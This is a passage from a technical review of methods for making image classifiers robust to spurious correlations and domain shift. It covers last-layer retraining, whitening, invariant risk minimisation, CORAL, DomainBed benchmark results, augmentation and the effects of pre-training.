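The third network's Waterbirds training data contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. On images without backgrounds, it still recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on such images. However, all four networks started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, so some of this ability may come from pretraining.

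A second experiment used networks without pre-training. The top half of each image showed a handwritten zero or one, which was the spurious feature. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the networks misclassified every image in the worst group, much as in Shah and colleagues' experiments. But a new linear classifier, fitted on group-balanced data to the features these networks had learned, did well on the worst group when the bottom picture was a digit or a piece of clothing.

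It did not do so for cars and trucks, the hardest of the three tasks. But when the top digit was wrong in 1% of the training images, the new classifier did almost as well on all three tasks as a network trained without the top digits. A network therefore seems to miss the core feature entirely only when the shortcut is nearly perfect and the core feature is much harder to learn.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested whether retraining the last layer helps with domain shift. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on a mixture of ordinary photographs and stylised copies, in which style transfer had removed the original texture. Accuracy on the artistic images of ImageNet-R rose from 23.8% to 27.2%, close to the 27.6% from training a whole network on the mixture. This gain may come partly from the stylised training photographs looking somewhat like the artwork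 in the test set. Accuracy on the noisy and blurred images of ImageNet-C rose only from 39.8% to 40.7%, compared with 45.7% for the whole network, so resistance to noise and blur apparently requires different features.

### Balancing the features or the classifier

In the SubpopBench experiment that balanced one part of the network at a time, Yang and colleagues trained the features normally, with balanced sampling, or with weights inversely proportional to group size. They trained the classifier in the same three ways and compared the combinations. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy (WGA) balancing each part added.

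| Part balanced | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Unseen attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | +8.1 | +11.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Features | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that ordinary features are good enough for some shifts but not for others. The first two columns support the first half, because balancing the features added nothing there. The evidence for the second half is weaker. The gain was only 1.1 points, and the paper's results are by default for training without group labels, where balancing means making the classes equal in size. MultiNLI, one of the datasets with attribute imbalance, already has equal classes. When Kirichenko and colleagues balanced the groups instead, a new last layer on ordinary features raised WGA on MultiNLI by 8.8 points.

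SubpopBench's result for unseen attributes has a similar weakness. On ImageNetBG, which tests objects on unfamiliar backgrounds, DFR scored 74.4% and ERM 76.8%. But Kirichenko and colleagues improved accuracy on the same kind of test by refitting the last layer on images with randomly exchanged backgrounds. The new layer also did better when the backgrounds were paintings, which were not in its training data. The ordinary features were therefore useful for unseen backgrounds, but the last layer had to be trained on data in which background and object were unrelated, and balancing the classes does not produce such data.

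This does not show that ordinary features are always good enough, since a network may still have learned a rare group's core feature poorly. Poor features could explain the small effects in the right half of the table, but so could balancing the wrong thing.

### Why retraining on skewed data seemed to help

Retraining on group-balanced data helps for the same reason that balancing the groups during full training does. The gains that earlier work reported with held-out data as skewed as the training data are harder to explain. Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the features of training examples in a class converge towards the class average.

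For waterbirds, that average would mostly reflect waterbirds on water, so the original last layer would classify waterbirds on land poorly. The features of held-out images would not collapse in this way, because the network had never trained on those images. Gradient descent on these features would then move the new last layer towards the maximum-margin classifier, which separates the classes with the widest gap. Under some conditions, that classifier also has the best worst-group accuracy.

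Hill and colleagues measured collapse with the quantity

NC₁ = (1/K) tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

where K is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the features within classes, and Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the covariance of the class averages. NC₁ tends to zero as the features collapse. On Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, it fell early in training and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual number of steps. The values for training and held-out data were also within a factor of ten of each other.

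The evidence did not support the second part of the hypothesis either. The new last layer had not reached the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual training. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data also predicted the group's test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the training data and the held-out data. They kept class sizes equal and the amount of data constant, and compared each retrained network with an ERM network trained on both sets together. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it hurt when they were worse balanced. A small transformer showed the same pattern on the two image datasets.

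Results on the four standard datasets in their natural proportions are consistent with this. Without balancing, retraining the last layer on held-out data with the same proportions as the training data either lowered WGA or left it within one standard deviation of ERM's on each dataset.

The paper also reports correlations above 0.9 between the WGA of ERM and of retrained networks on Waterbirds and CivilComments. These are weaker support for the explanation because they apparently compare networks across five training ratios while the held-out ratio stays fixed. They suggest that better-balanced training data help a retrained network too, since the correlation would be low if the held-out data alone determined its WGA.

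### How class labels and errors balance the groups

Several successful methods fit the last layer without group labels. Class-balanced retraining fits it on held-out data with the same number of examples from each class. Balancing the classes also changes each group's share of the data. In CelebA, it raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to about 2.9%.

Hill and colleagues found another reason for the earlier success of last-layer retraining. It started from networks trained on repeated examples of the rarer class, which lowers WGA over a long training run on CelebA and CivilComments. Retraining recovered the lost WGA because a linear layer on fixed features does not have the same problem. It could match the WGA of the best class-balanced ERM network but seldom exceeded it. On MultiNLI, ERM beat every version of retraining they tried without group labels.

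Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) goes further and gives more weight to held-out examples that the original network finds difficult. The weight of example i is

ωᵢ = β_yᵢ exp(−γ p̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β_yⱼ exp(−γ p̂ⱼ)

where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the original network gives to the correct label, β_y is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class y, and γ controls how much difficulty counts. With γ = 0, the weights balance only the classes.

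Suppose that the held-out data contain 19 waterbirds on water for every one on land. The network gives the correct label a probability of 95% on water and 20% on land. With γ = 4, the weight of an image on land divided by that of an image on water is

exp(−4 × 0.20) / exp(−4 × 0.95) = e³ ≈ 20

so the two groups have almost the same total weight, although AFR has never seen a group label. The same formula gives extra weight to a blurred or mislabelled image, since the network is likely to get that wrong too. AFR also needs held-out data, since a network makes few errors on examples that it has fitted.

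Equal group sizes were again not always best. In Hill and colleagues' experiments, WGA on MultiNLI fell as the minority and majority groups approached equal size. For DFR on CelebA, balancing the groups by discarding examples from the larger ones worked better than repeating or reweighting examples from the smaller ones.

### The Waterbirds validation set

The balanced backgrounds of the Waterbirds validation set give last-layer methods a large advantage. According to Hill and colleagues, the set contains 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. Making the two classes equal in size therefore makes the four groups equal as well.

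In SubpopBench, DFR scored 89.0% on Waterbirds without group labels, while ERM scored 69.1%. Yang and colleagues describe DFR as refitting the last layer on a balanced validation set. Even if they balanced only the classes, DFR would have trained its last layer on data with nearly perfectly balanced groups.

Classifier retraining (CRT) also freezes the features and balances the classes, but it fits the new last layer on the skewed training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) without group labels.

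| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Mean of all twelve | Mean without Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| CRT | 76.3% | 69.6% | 67.8% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 65.1% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 66.2% | 64.2% |

On Waterbirds, CRT gained 7.2 points and DFR gained 19.9. Most of the 12.7-point difference probably comes from DFR's balanced validation images, although DFR also uses different regularisation and retrains on held-out examples rather than ones the network has already seen. On CelebA, where the validation set is as skewed as the training set, DFR beat CRT by only 4.1 points, and on CivilComments and MultiNLI it did worse than CRT.

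Without Waterbirds, DFR's mean falls about a point below CRT's. DFR may also have benefited on NICO++, because the validation set there includes groups absent from training. A developer whose validation data have the same skew as the training data should expect gains closer to CRT's, unless some of the data have group labels.

### Whitening the features

Balancing changes the data for the last layer. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, change the features instead. A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to a network's frozen features, usually with a penalty on large weights. This penalty favours directions in which the features vary widely, because a small weight is enough to produce a large effect there. Written in terms of each direction's effect on the output, v_k, the penalty is proportional to

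Σ_k v_k² / λ_k

where λ_k is the variance of the features in direction k. If the background varies with a variance of 25 and the bird's shape with a variance of 1, the same effect costs 25 times as much through shape as through the background. Whitening centres the features, removes the correlations between them and rescales every direction to a variance of 1, so the costs become equal. It needs no group labels.

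Holstege and colleagues prove that this works in a simple model with one core feature, one spurious feature and more noise features than training examples. In their simulated example, the spurious feature matches the label in 90% of cases and has five times the scale of the core feature. By their theorem, with enough data, the core feature has an effect of about 0.97 on the output and the spurious feature about 0.02, regardless of the spurious feature's scale.

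These limits are the weights of a least-squares regression on the two features. In the 95/90 example, where the spurious feature is more reliable, least squares gives it a weight of 0.67 and the core feature 0.32. Even with whitening, the classifier would therefore still follow the spurious feature whenever the two disagreed.

Holstege and colleagues fitted class-balanced probes to the features of fine-tuned networks on real data. Whitening raised WGA on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation, which rescales each feature but leaves the correlations between them. It also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. The whitened MultiNLI classifier did rely on lower-variance directions, so the negation shortcut may not be a high-variance feature. Results were broadly similar for newer transformer networks, except that standardisation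 worked as well as whitening on CelebA.

Whitening also improved DFR and AFR on Waterbirds, but did not significantly improve their WGA on the other two datasets. The Waterbirds result may not carry over to the standard benchmark, because Holstege and colleagues used a validation set with the same skew as the training set. Their validation set had only 13 waterbirds on land, so each group-balanced sample for DFR contained at most 52 images, compared with 532 in the standard version. With so few images, many classifiers fit the data equally well and the penalty has more influence on which one DFR selects, so whitening can help more.

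## Invariance penalties and data augmentation

Rebalancing can weaken a shortcut, but the developer usually has to know which attribute to balance. Invariance methods only need training data from several known domains, such as hospitals or countries. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the idea with pictures of cows from two countries, where 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass varies, so it is probably spurious, whereas cows have the same shape in both countries. Ordinary training shuffles the pictures together and discards this difference between countries. Giving one country more weight doesn't help either, since any mixture of the two still has at least 80% of its cows on grass.

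### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits a network into features Φ and a final classifier w. If R_e is the average loss in domain e, IRM minimises

Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best classifier for the features Φ in every training domain

The sum rewards accurate predictions. The condition means that refitting the last layer on any single domain would not improve it there. This problem is hard to solve exactly, because checking the condition requires fitting a classifier in each domain, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty:

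Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (∂R_e(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the output of the whole network and w is a single number that multiplies it. A nonzero derivative means that the loss in that domain would fall if the network were either more confident or less confident, so the network is not optimal there. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, and that the ground indicates the right animal in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from the other, while the animal's shape indicates the right animal in 80% of the pictures from both. A classifier trained on the ground alone gives its answers a probability of 85%, which is too high for one country and too low for the other. The derivatives in the IRM penalty are about 0.087 and −0.087, so the penalty is about 0.015λ. A classifier based on shape has no penalty, but its summed loss is higher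 (1.00 against 0.85), so it has the lower IRM objective only if λ is above about 10. A developer who chose λ by accuracy on more pictures from the same two countries would still choose the ground classifier, because it is right 85% of the time and the shape classifier 80%.

The penalty cannot detect a shortcut that is equally reliable in every training domain. If the ground predicted the label correctly in 90% of the pictures from both countries, it would look as invariant as shape. IRM's main theorem therefore requires sufficiently diverse training domains. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that the theorem also covers only linear models.

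The core feature may also fail the test. Suppose that a shadow on the lung appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of other patients, at every hospital. A patient with the shadow then has an 80% chance of having pneumonia at a hospital where 34% of patients have it, but a 7% chance at one where 1% do. No single classifier based on the shadow is optimal at both hospitals, so IRM penalises a genuine sign of the disease. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) argues that a classifier should use information about the domain when the probability of a label given the input changes between domains. In that case, pooling the domains for ordinary training is also provably suboptimal.

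### CORAL and the wrong kind of invariance

Correlation alignment (CORAL) makes the features themselves look alike across domains. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, designed it for developers who have labelled data from one domain and unlabelled data from the domain where the model will work. Their objective is

classification loss + λ · (1/4d²) ‖C₁ − C₂‖²

where C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices of the network's d features in the two domains, and the last factor is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. If one of two uncorrelated features measures colourfulness and has a variance of 4 in photographs and 1 in paintings, while the other feature varies equally in both, the CORAL term is (4 − 1)² / (4 × 2²), or about 0.56. The network can reduce it by relying on features that vary to the same degree in both. On its own, this term would be zero if the network gave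 every image identical features, so the classification loss has to keep the features useful.

On photographs of 31 kinds of office object, CORAL raised average accuracy in the new domain from 70.1% to 72.1%. Developers who have no data from the test domain can apply the same penalty between training domains. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) notes that covariances capture only part of the difference between two distributions.

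CORAL can also remove differences between domains that should remain. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, the rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. A feature that was 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise would therefore have a variance of 0.225 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH, and CORAL would penalise it even though it detects pneumonia perfectly. IRM would not penalise this feature, because it means the same thing at both hospitals.

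### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of such methods, but had tested them with different networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared ERM with thirteen of them under the same conditions, in a benchmark called DomainBed. It has seven image datasets: PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita, DomainNet and two sets of handwritten digits, Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST. The domains in Rotated MNIST differ in the angle of the digits, and those in Colored MNIST differ in how colour relates to the label.

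For each dataset, the researchers held out one domain at a time and trained on the others. They tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, for a total of 58,000 models. Except on the digits, every method started from a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and used the same basic augmentation. They selected models by three rules:

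- Training-domain validation uses accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains with each training domain left out in turn, and uses the average accuracy on the omitted domains. It then retrains on all of them.
- Test-domain validation is an oracle that uses images from the test domain. To limit the advantage, the researchers checked only the final checkpoint for each combination of hyperparameters.

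The next table gives accuracy under training-domain validation. The mean includes Rotated MNIST, on which every method scored about 98%.

| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5% | 77.5% | 85.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 66.6% |
| CORAL | 51.5% | 78.8% | 86.2% | 68.7% | 47.6% | 41.5% | 67.5% |
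| Mixup | 52.1% | 77.4% | 84.6% | 68.1% | 47.9% | 39.2% | 66.7% |
| IRM | 52.0% | 78.5% | 83.5% | 64.3% | 47.6% | 33.9% | 65.4% |
| Group DRO | 52.1% | 76.7% | 84.4% | 66.0% | 43.2% | 33.3% | 64.8% |

CORAL had the highest mean of all fourteen methods, 0.9 points above ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ERM by more than one point and that no improvement was statistically significant. They suggested that most methods came so close to ERM partly because a penalty's coefficient can be set so low that the method behaves like ERM.

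The choice of selection rule had a larger effect than most of the methods:

| Selection rule | ERM | CORAL | Mixup | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6% | 67.5% | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.2% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 62.0% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.7% | 69.2% | 69.0% | 66.9% |

CORAL's lead under leave-one-domain-out validation is 1.8 points, which contradicts the claim that no method gained more than one point. More than half of that lead comes from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita, where results varied widely between repetitions. But CORAL's advantage is probably not all chance, because its lead on OfficeHome under training-domain validation is 2.2 points, about five times the standard error.

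In DomainBed, IRM's advantage over ERM on Colored MNIST depended on the model-selection rule. The two scored about the same under training-domain validation, but IRM scored 67.7% and ERM 57.8% with the oracle, which uses test data to select the model. As in the cows and camels example, a network that uses the shortcut scores well on validation images from the training domains. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) states that most specialised methods beat ERM on toy problems such as Colored MNIST, but in DomainBed IRM clearly did so only with oracle selection.

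### Replies and later claims

Carefully tuned ERM averaged 81.9% accuracy on four of the datasets, compared with an average of 81.6% for the best previously published result on each. However, some of the earlier methods used the smaller ResNet-18, and the larger network alone added 3.7 points to ERM's average accuracy in DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that other methods might also improve with better implementations.

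IRM's poor mean may partly reflect short training on DomainNet. On the other datasets, it averaged 70.6%, almost the same as ERM's 70.9%. The training loss on DomainNet was still falling at DomainBed's limit of 5,000 steps, so Yu and colleagues trained for three times as long. With label-free pre-training, IRM then scored 39.1% on DomainNet and ERM 39.3%. In the same experiments, CORAL's benefit depended on the network. Its average lead over ERM was 2.1 points with ResNet-50 but only 0.1 with a vision transformer.

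*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that the average and the worst accuracy over test domains can both hide a method's gains, and recommends comparing the whole distribution of losses over domains. This comparison would be informative for a model tested at a hundred hospitals, but it is harder to make with PACS, which has only four domains.

Many later papers claim larger gains over ERM, but their baselines are often unreliable. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) re-ran ERM and IB-ERM on Terra Incognita. ERM scored 49.0% instead of the published 46.1%, and IB-ERM scored 50.3% instead of 56.4%, so IB-ERM's lead shrank from 10.3 points to 1.3. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) lists DomainNet scores of 44.0% for ERM and 41.5% for CORAL. The CORAL score matches DomainBed's from 2021, but the ERM score is 3.1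 points higher than DomainBed's, so the two results probably come from different training set-ups.

Stronger pre-training makes newer record scores even harder to interpret. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied methods that fine-tune CLIP. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely CLIP matched each test image with the name of its class. After fine-tuning, accuracy was nearly perfect on well-matched images and could be close to zero on poorly matched ones. On the poorly matched images, the recent method CLIPood did slightly worse than a combination of older methods. The fine-tuned models' high scores therefore depend heavily on what CLIP had already learned.

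ERM has also improved. *ERM++* (2023) adds several components to ordinary training and reports a 15% improvement over DomainBed's version with vision transformers. SWAD, the weight-averaging method that Yu and colleagues ranked first, also has no invariance penalty.

Recent evidence still gives little reason to prefer a specialised objective. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) trained networks to recognise activities from phone sensors. No objective significantly beat ERM, and several did significantly worse in one of the two settings. ERM++ came closest, with an average gain of 0.8 points. Because the networks started from random weights, leakage from pre-training cannot explain these results. A developer with several training domains should therefore start with well-tuned ERM and try CORAL as an alternative that adds little computation.

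### Augmentation as missing variation

An invariance penalty can only use variation that the training domains already contain. Augmentation adds variation by altering the training images while keeping their labels correct. In the first version of the DomainBed paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) describe this as "feature removal". For example, a network trained on both colour and greyscale copies of each picture learns to rely less on colour. This helps if colour is the shortcut, but it hurts if the network needs colour to distinguish two species of bird.

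In DomainBed's ERM experiments, random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional greyscale raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 83.2% to 85.5% on PACS and from 41.5% to 46.1% on Terra Incognita, although the Terra Incognita result is noisy. The same augmentations lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on VLCS and OfficeHome, and by half a point on DomainNet. The benefit may be larger for a network trained from scratch, because the pre-trained ResNet-50 had already learned from augmented images.

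Mixup blends two training examples and their labels:

x = m·xᵢ + (1 − m)·xⱼ  and  y = m·yᵢ + (1 − m)·yⱼ

where m is a random number between 0 and 1. DomainBed's version takes the two examples from randomly chosen domains. Blending random pairs does not remove a spurious correlation, though. If a waterbird on water makes up 70% of a picture and a landbird on land the other 30%, the background still matches the label.

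A variant called LISA chooses pairs by their labels and domains, using two strategies. The first blends examples that have the same label but come from different domains or groups. Blending a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land, for example, mixes the backgrounds but keeps the label "waterbird". If LISA does the same for landbirds, and m is as likely to favour one background as the other, the background no longer indicates the label. The second strategy blends examples with different labels from the same domain. LISA needs domain or group labels, however, and on Waterbirds every waterbird blended by the first strategy would reuse one of only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land.

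Other augmentations add noise, blur or a new artistic style. Around 2020, researchers already disagreed about whether these help with natural shifts. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial corruptions predicted little about robustness to new photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) found that augmentation helped with some natural changes in texture and fine image detail, but not with others, such as a change of country. According to *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a large 2021 comparison by Wiles and colleagues found that augmentation and pre-training helped in many settings, but that the best method varied with the dataset and the shift. These findings fit the idea of feature removal, because blurring a photograph of a shop in one country does not show a network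 what shops look like in another.

### Several shifts at once

Jeon and colleagues made a broader comparison of 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, training over 100,000 models. They wanted to know what happens when shifts occur together, as when a new set of camera traps also records a different mix of animals. From five datasets with labelled attributes, they built training sets with a spurious correlation, a rare or missing attribute value, or a combination of these. In one shape-recognition dataset, for example, they could link the shape's colour to the label while leaving out one background colour. The test sets contained all combinations of attribute values equally often. These five datasets gave 165 pairs, and three WILDS datasets (camera traps, satellite images and tumours) provided the other three.

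All the methods in the following table used a ResNet-18, either trained from scratch or pre-trained on ImageNet. The figures are average accuracies for each family of methods.

| Family | Constructed shifts, from scratch | Constructed shifts, pre-trained | WILDS, from scratch | WILDS, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentations | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Single-domain generalisation | 63.2% | 80.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |
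| De-biasing | 64.7% | 77.8% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| IRM and two related methods | 60.5% | 81.0% | 47.6% | 63.9% |
| Worst-group methods | 61.6% | 78.5% | 44.3% | 63.3% |
| ResNet-18 with ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |

Standard augmentations, such as AutoAugment, which applies a previously learned set of image changes, came first in three of the four columns. Jeon and colleagues conclude that they are the best methods overall on both artificial and real data. In the third column, however, augmentation did worse than ordinary training. With pre-training on WILDS, augmentation led single-domain generalisation by only half a point, which is within the reported margins of error. Three of the four single-domain generalisation methods also create altered training images, by adding adversarial noise or by learning which changes to make.

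The constructed shifts may favour augmentation. In two of the five datasets, the shifting attributes include the colours of the object and the background. Standard augmentations can change these colours directly, but they cannot produce rear views of a toy car from images of its front. The gain of 6.7 points over ordinary training on WILDS with pre-training is therefore better evidence for practical use, though it comes from only three datasets.

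IRM scored below ordinary training in all four columns. The constructed training sets are a weak test of IRM because they have no obvious domains to compare. CausIRL-C, a related method that matches feature distributions, scored above ordinary training in all four columns, and its 54.4% was the best result on WILDS without pre-training.

Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, and combining it with a rare or missing attribute value hardly lowered accuracy further. Methods that helped with one kind of shift also tended to help with the others. In SubpopBench, the effect of rebalancing varied more from shift to shift, perhaps because rebalancing adds no new images.

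Jeon and colleagues also tested seven models that could classify the images without further training, including CLIP and GPT-4o. These averaged 82.3% accuracy on the constructed shifts but only 32.2% on WILDS. All seven date from 2024 or earlier. Rewording the prompt could lower a model's accuracy by up to 37 points.

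## Pre-training data, architecture and fine-tuning

Pre-training adds variation from other data, whereas augmentation can only alter images that the developer already has. The network first learns from a large general dataset, then continues training on data for the task, a step called fine-tuning. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, starting from ImageNet weights raised accuracy on the constructed shifts by more than any family of methods did. But pre-training does not help with every shift, and fine-tuning can undo some of its benefit.

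### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

Most ImageNet classifiers score about 12 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original test set, while the original CLIP models lose only 6. CLIP differs from those classifiers in several ways, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examines five that might explain the smaller drop: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the prompts that name the classes at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains the network to match each image with its own caption.

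To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of these images. They trained CLIP on the images with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with the class labels. On most test sets, both kinds of model fell near the same line relating OOD accuracy to ImageNet accuracy, so the captions added no effective robustness. Starting with the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP raised accuracy but still gave no effective robustness.

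They then took a dataset that produces robust CLIP models, nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images, and removed most of the language. They first trained a network on the images alone, by having it match altered copies of the same picture. The researchers fine-tuned this network as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained with all the captions.

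The prompts and the loss did not explain CLIP's robustness either. In over a hundred experiments with different prompts, effective robustness rose only as much as it would if CLIP had guessed at random on some images. Other contrastive methods, trained on ImageNet, had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of training images based on earlier work, in which training on a random sample of the same data moved models along the line but not off it.

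The remaining explanation is the kind of images in the training data. Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to more diverse training data, but they did not vary diversity by itself, so we cannot tell from their experiments which property of the images matters. For drawings, much of the robustness comes from domain contamination, meaning that the training data already contained drawings.

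### What pre-training can and cannot repair

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, propose a rule of thumb: pre-training helps a model with inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data, but not with biases in those data. They prove a version of this for logistic regression, where gradient descent ends at

ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to all the fine-tuning inputs)

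Here w_init is the vector of initial weights, and w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. Suppose one input feature describes colour and another describes night-time lighting, and all the fine-tuning photographs were taken in daytime, so the lighting feature is always zero. The gradient for its weight is then also zero, and the weight keeps its value from pre-training. If that value is good, it will help the model on night-time photographs. But the colour weight ends at the same value wherever it started, so if colour is a shortcut in the fine-tuning data, the model will use it.

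The theorem does not determine how a deep network behaves on familiar inputs, because the network can fit them in many ways. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore made four shifted versions of ImageNet. Two introduced no unfamiliar inputs. In one of these, a colour tint was correlated with the label in training but not in the test, and in the other, the class frequencies changed. Of the remaining two, one had test images with unfamiliar tints and the other had upside-down test images. Fine-tuned vision transformers had close to zero effective robustness on the first two shifts and substantial effective robustness on the other two.

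Natural datasets mostly fit the same rule. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pre-trained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained only on ImageNet. Some of the pre-trained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-V2, the highest effective robustness was 1.8 points, even though the largest model had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on two billion captioned images. The researchers also used a classifier to split each test set into images that looked like ImageNet and images that did not. On sketches and artistic renditions, pre-training helped more with the images that did not look like ImageNet.

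Without any fine-tuning, the original CLIP lost 6 points less than ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-V2. This seems to conflict with the suggestion that pre-training cannot help much on this dataset because its photographs are harder rather than unfamiliar. Fine-tuning may have removed an advantage that pre-training gave other models, or CLIP may lose less because it never adapted to the particular photographs in ImageNet.

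If pre-training and rebalancing fix different failures, there is reason to combine them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on the WILDS satellite images, where a model has to handle images from later years and perform well in every region. Pre-training and rebalancing with deep feature reweighting (DFR) each increased effective robustness, and the combination increased it more than either alone. The two methods also corrected errors on largely different images.

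Another option is to fine-tune on a small dataset without the bias. For the CelebA hair-colour task, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took portraits of women and edited a copy of each to change blond hair to another colour, or the reverse, so that age, hairstyle and other attributes were the same in both classes. A CLIP model fine-tuned on only 64 of these images had high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though the set contained no men. Fine-tuning the same model on the whole of CelebA gave very little effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on the edited portraits needed many more of them to reach a similar accuracy. The approach requires knowing the core feature and being able to change it alone, which is harder to do with a tumour than with hair colour.

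### Larger pre-training sets and the worst group

SubpopBench seems to contradict the rule of thumb, because larger pre-training sets raised worst-group accuracy on data with spurious correlations. Yang and colleagues trained vision transformers of the same size from different pre-trained weights, without group labels. The last column of the table is the mean over three methods (ERM, Just Train Twice and DFR) and three datasets (Waterbirds, CheXpert and NICO++).

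| Pre-training data | Images | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR | CheXpert, ERM | CheXpert, DFR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, class labels | 1.2 million | 49.4% | 81.2% | 40.4% | 71.5% | 49.8% |
| ImageNet-21K, class labels | 14 million | 69.9% | 88.9% | 47.5% | 71.3% | 62.1% |
| Instagram, hashtags | 3.6 billion | 82.7% | 88.6% | 52.5% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| OpenAI's CLIP data, captions | 400 million | 26.5% | 77.4% | 42.2% | 70.4% | 48.0% |
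| LAION-2B, captions | 2.3 billion | 45.2% | 78.4% | 49.2% | 69.7% | 49.8% |

The number of images cannot be the whole explanation, because the network pre-trained on two billion captioned images did no better on average than the one pre-trained on ImageNet. The two networks also differed in their type of supervision, and Yang and colleagues found that pre-training with labels usually beat the alternatives. Nearly half of the rise from 49.8% to 65.6% comes from NICO++, whose small test groups make the scores noisy. For a ResNet-50, pre-training on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet raised the mean by only 1.5 points.

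The gains also depended on the method. On Waterbirds, the Instagram images added 33 points with ERM but 7 with DFR. On CheXpert, they added 12 points with ERM and none with DFR. A developer who can refit the last layer on balanced data therefore has less to gain from a larger pre-training set.

These results are compatible with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' findings, because effective robustness excludes any gain that ordinary accuracy predicts. A network with better features for birds will classify more birds correctly in every group, including the rare groups. It may also learn more from the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set. Pre-training can raise worst-group accuracy even when the network still learns the shortcut from the fine-tuning data.

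### Architecture

*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,000 vision transformers, 1,000 from each of three families, on eight shifted versions of ImageNet to measure how much a network's design affects out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The gap in OOD accuracy between the best and worst networks within each family averaged 3.8, 4.9 and 2.7 points, and reached 11.85 points on one shift.

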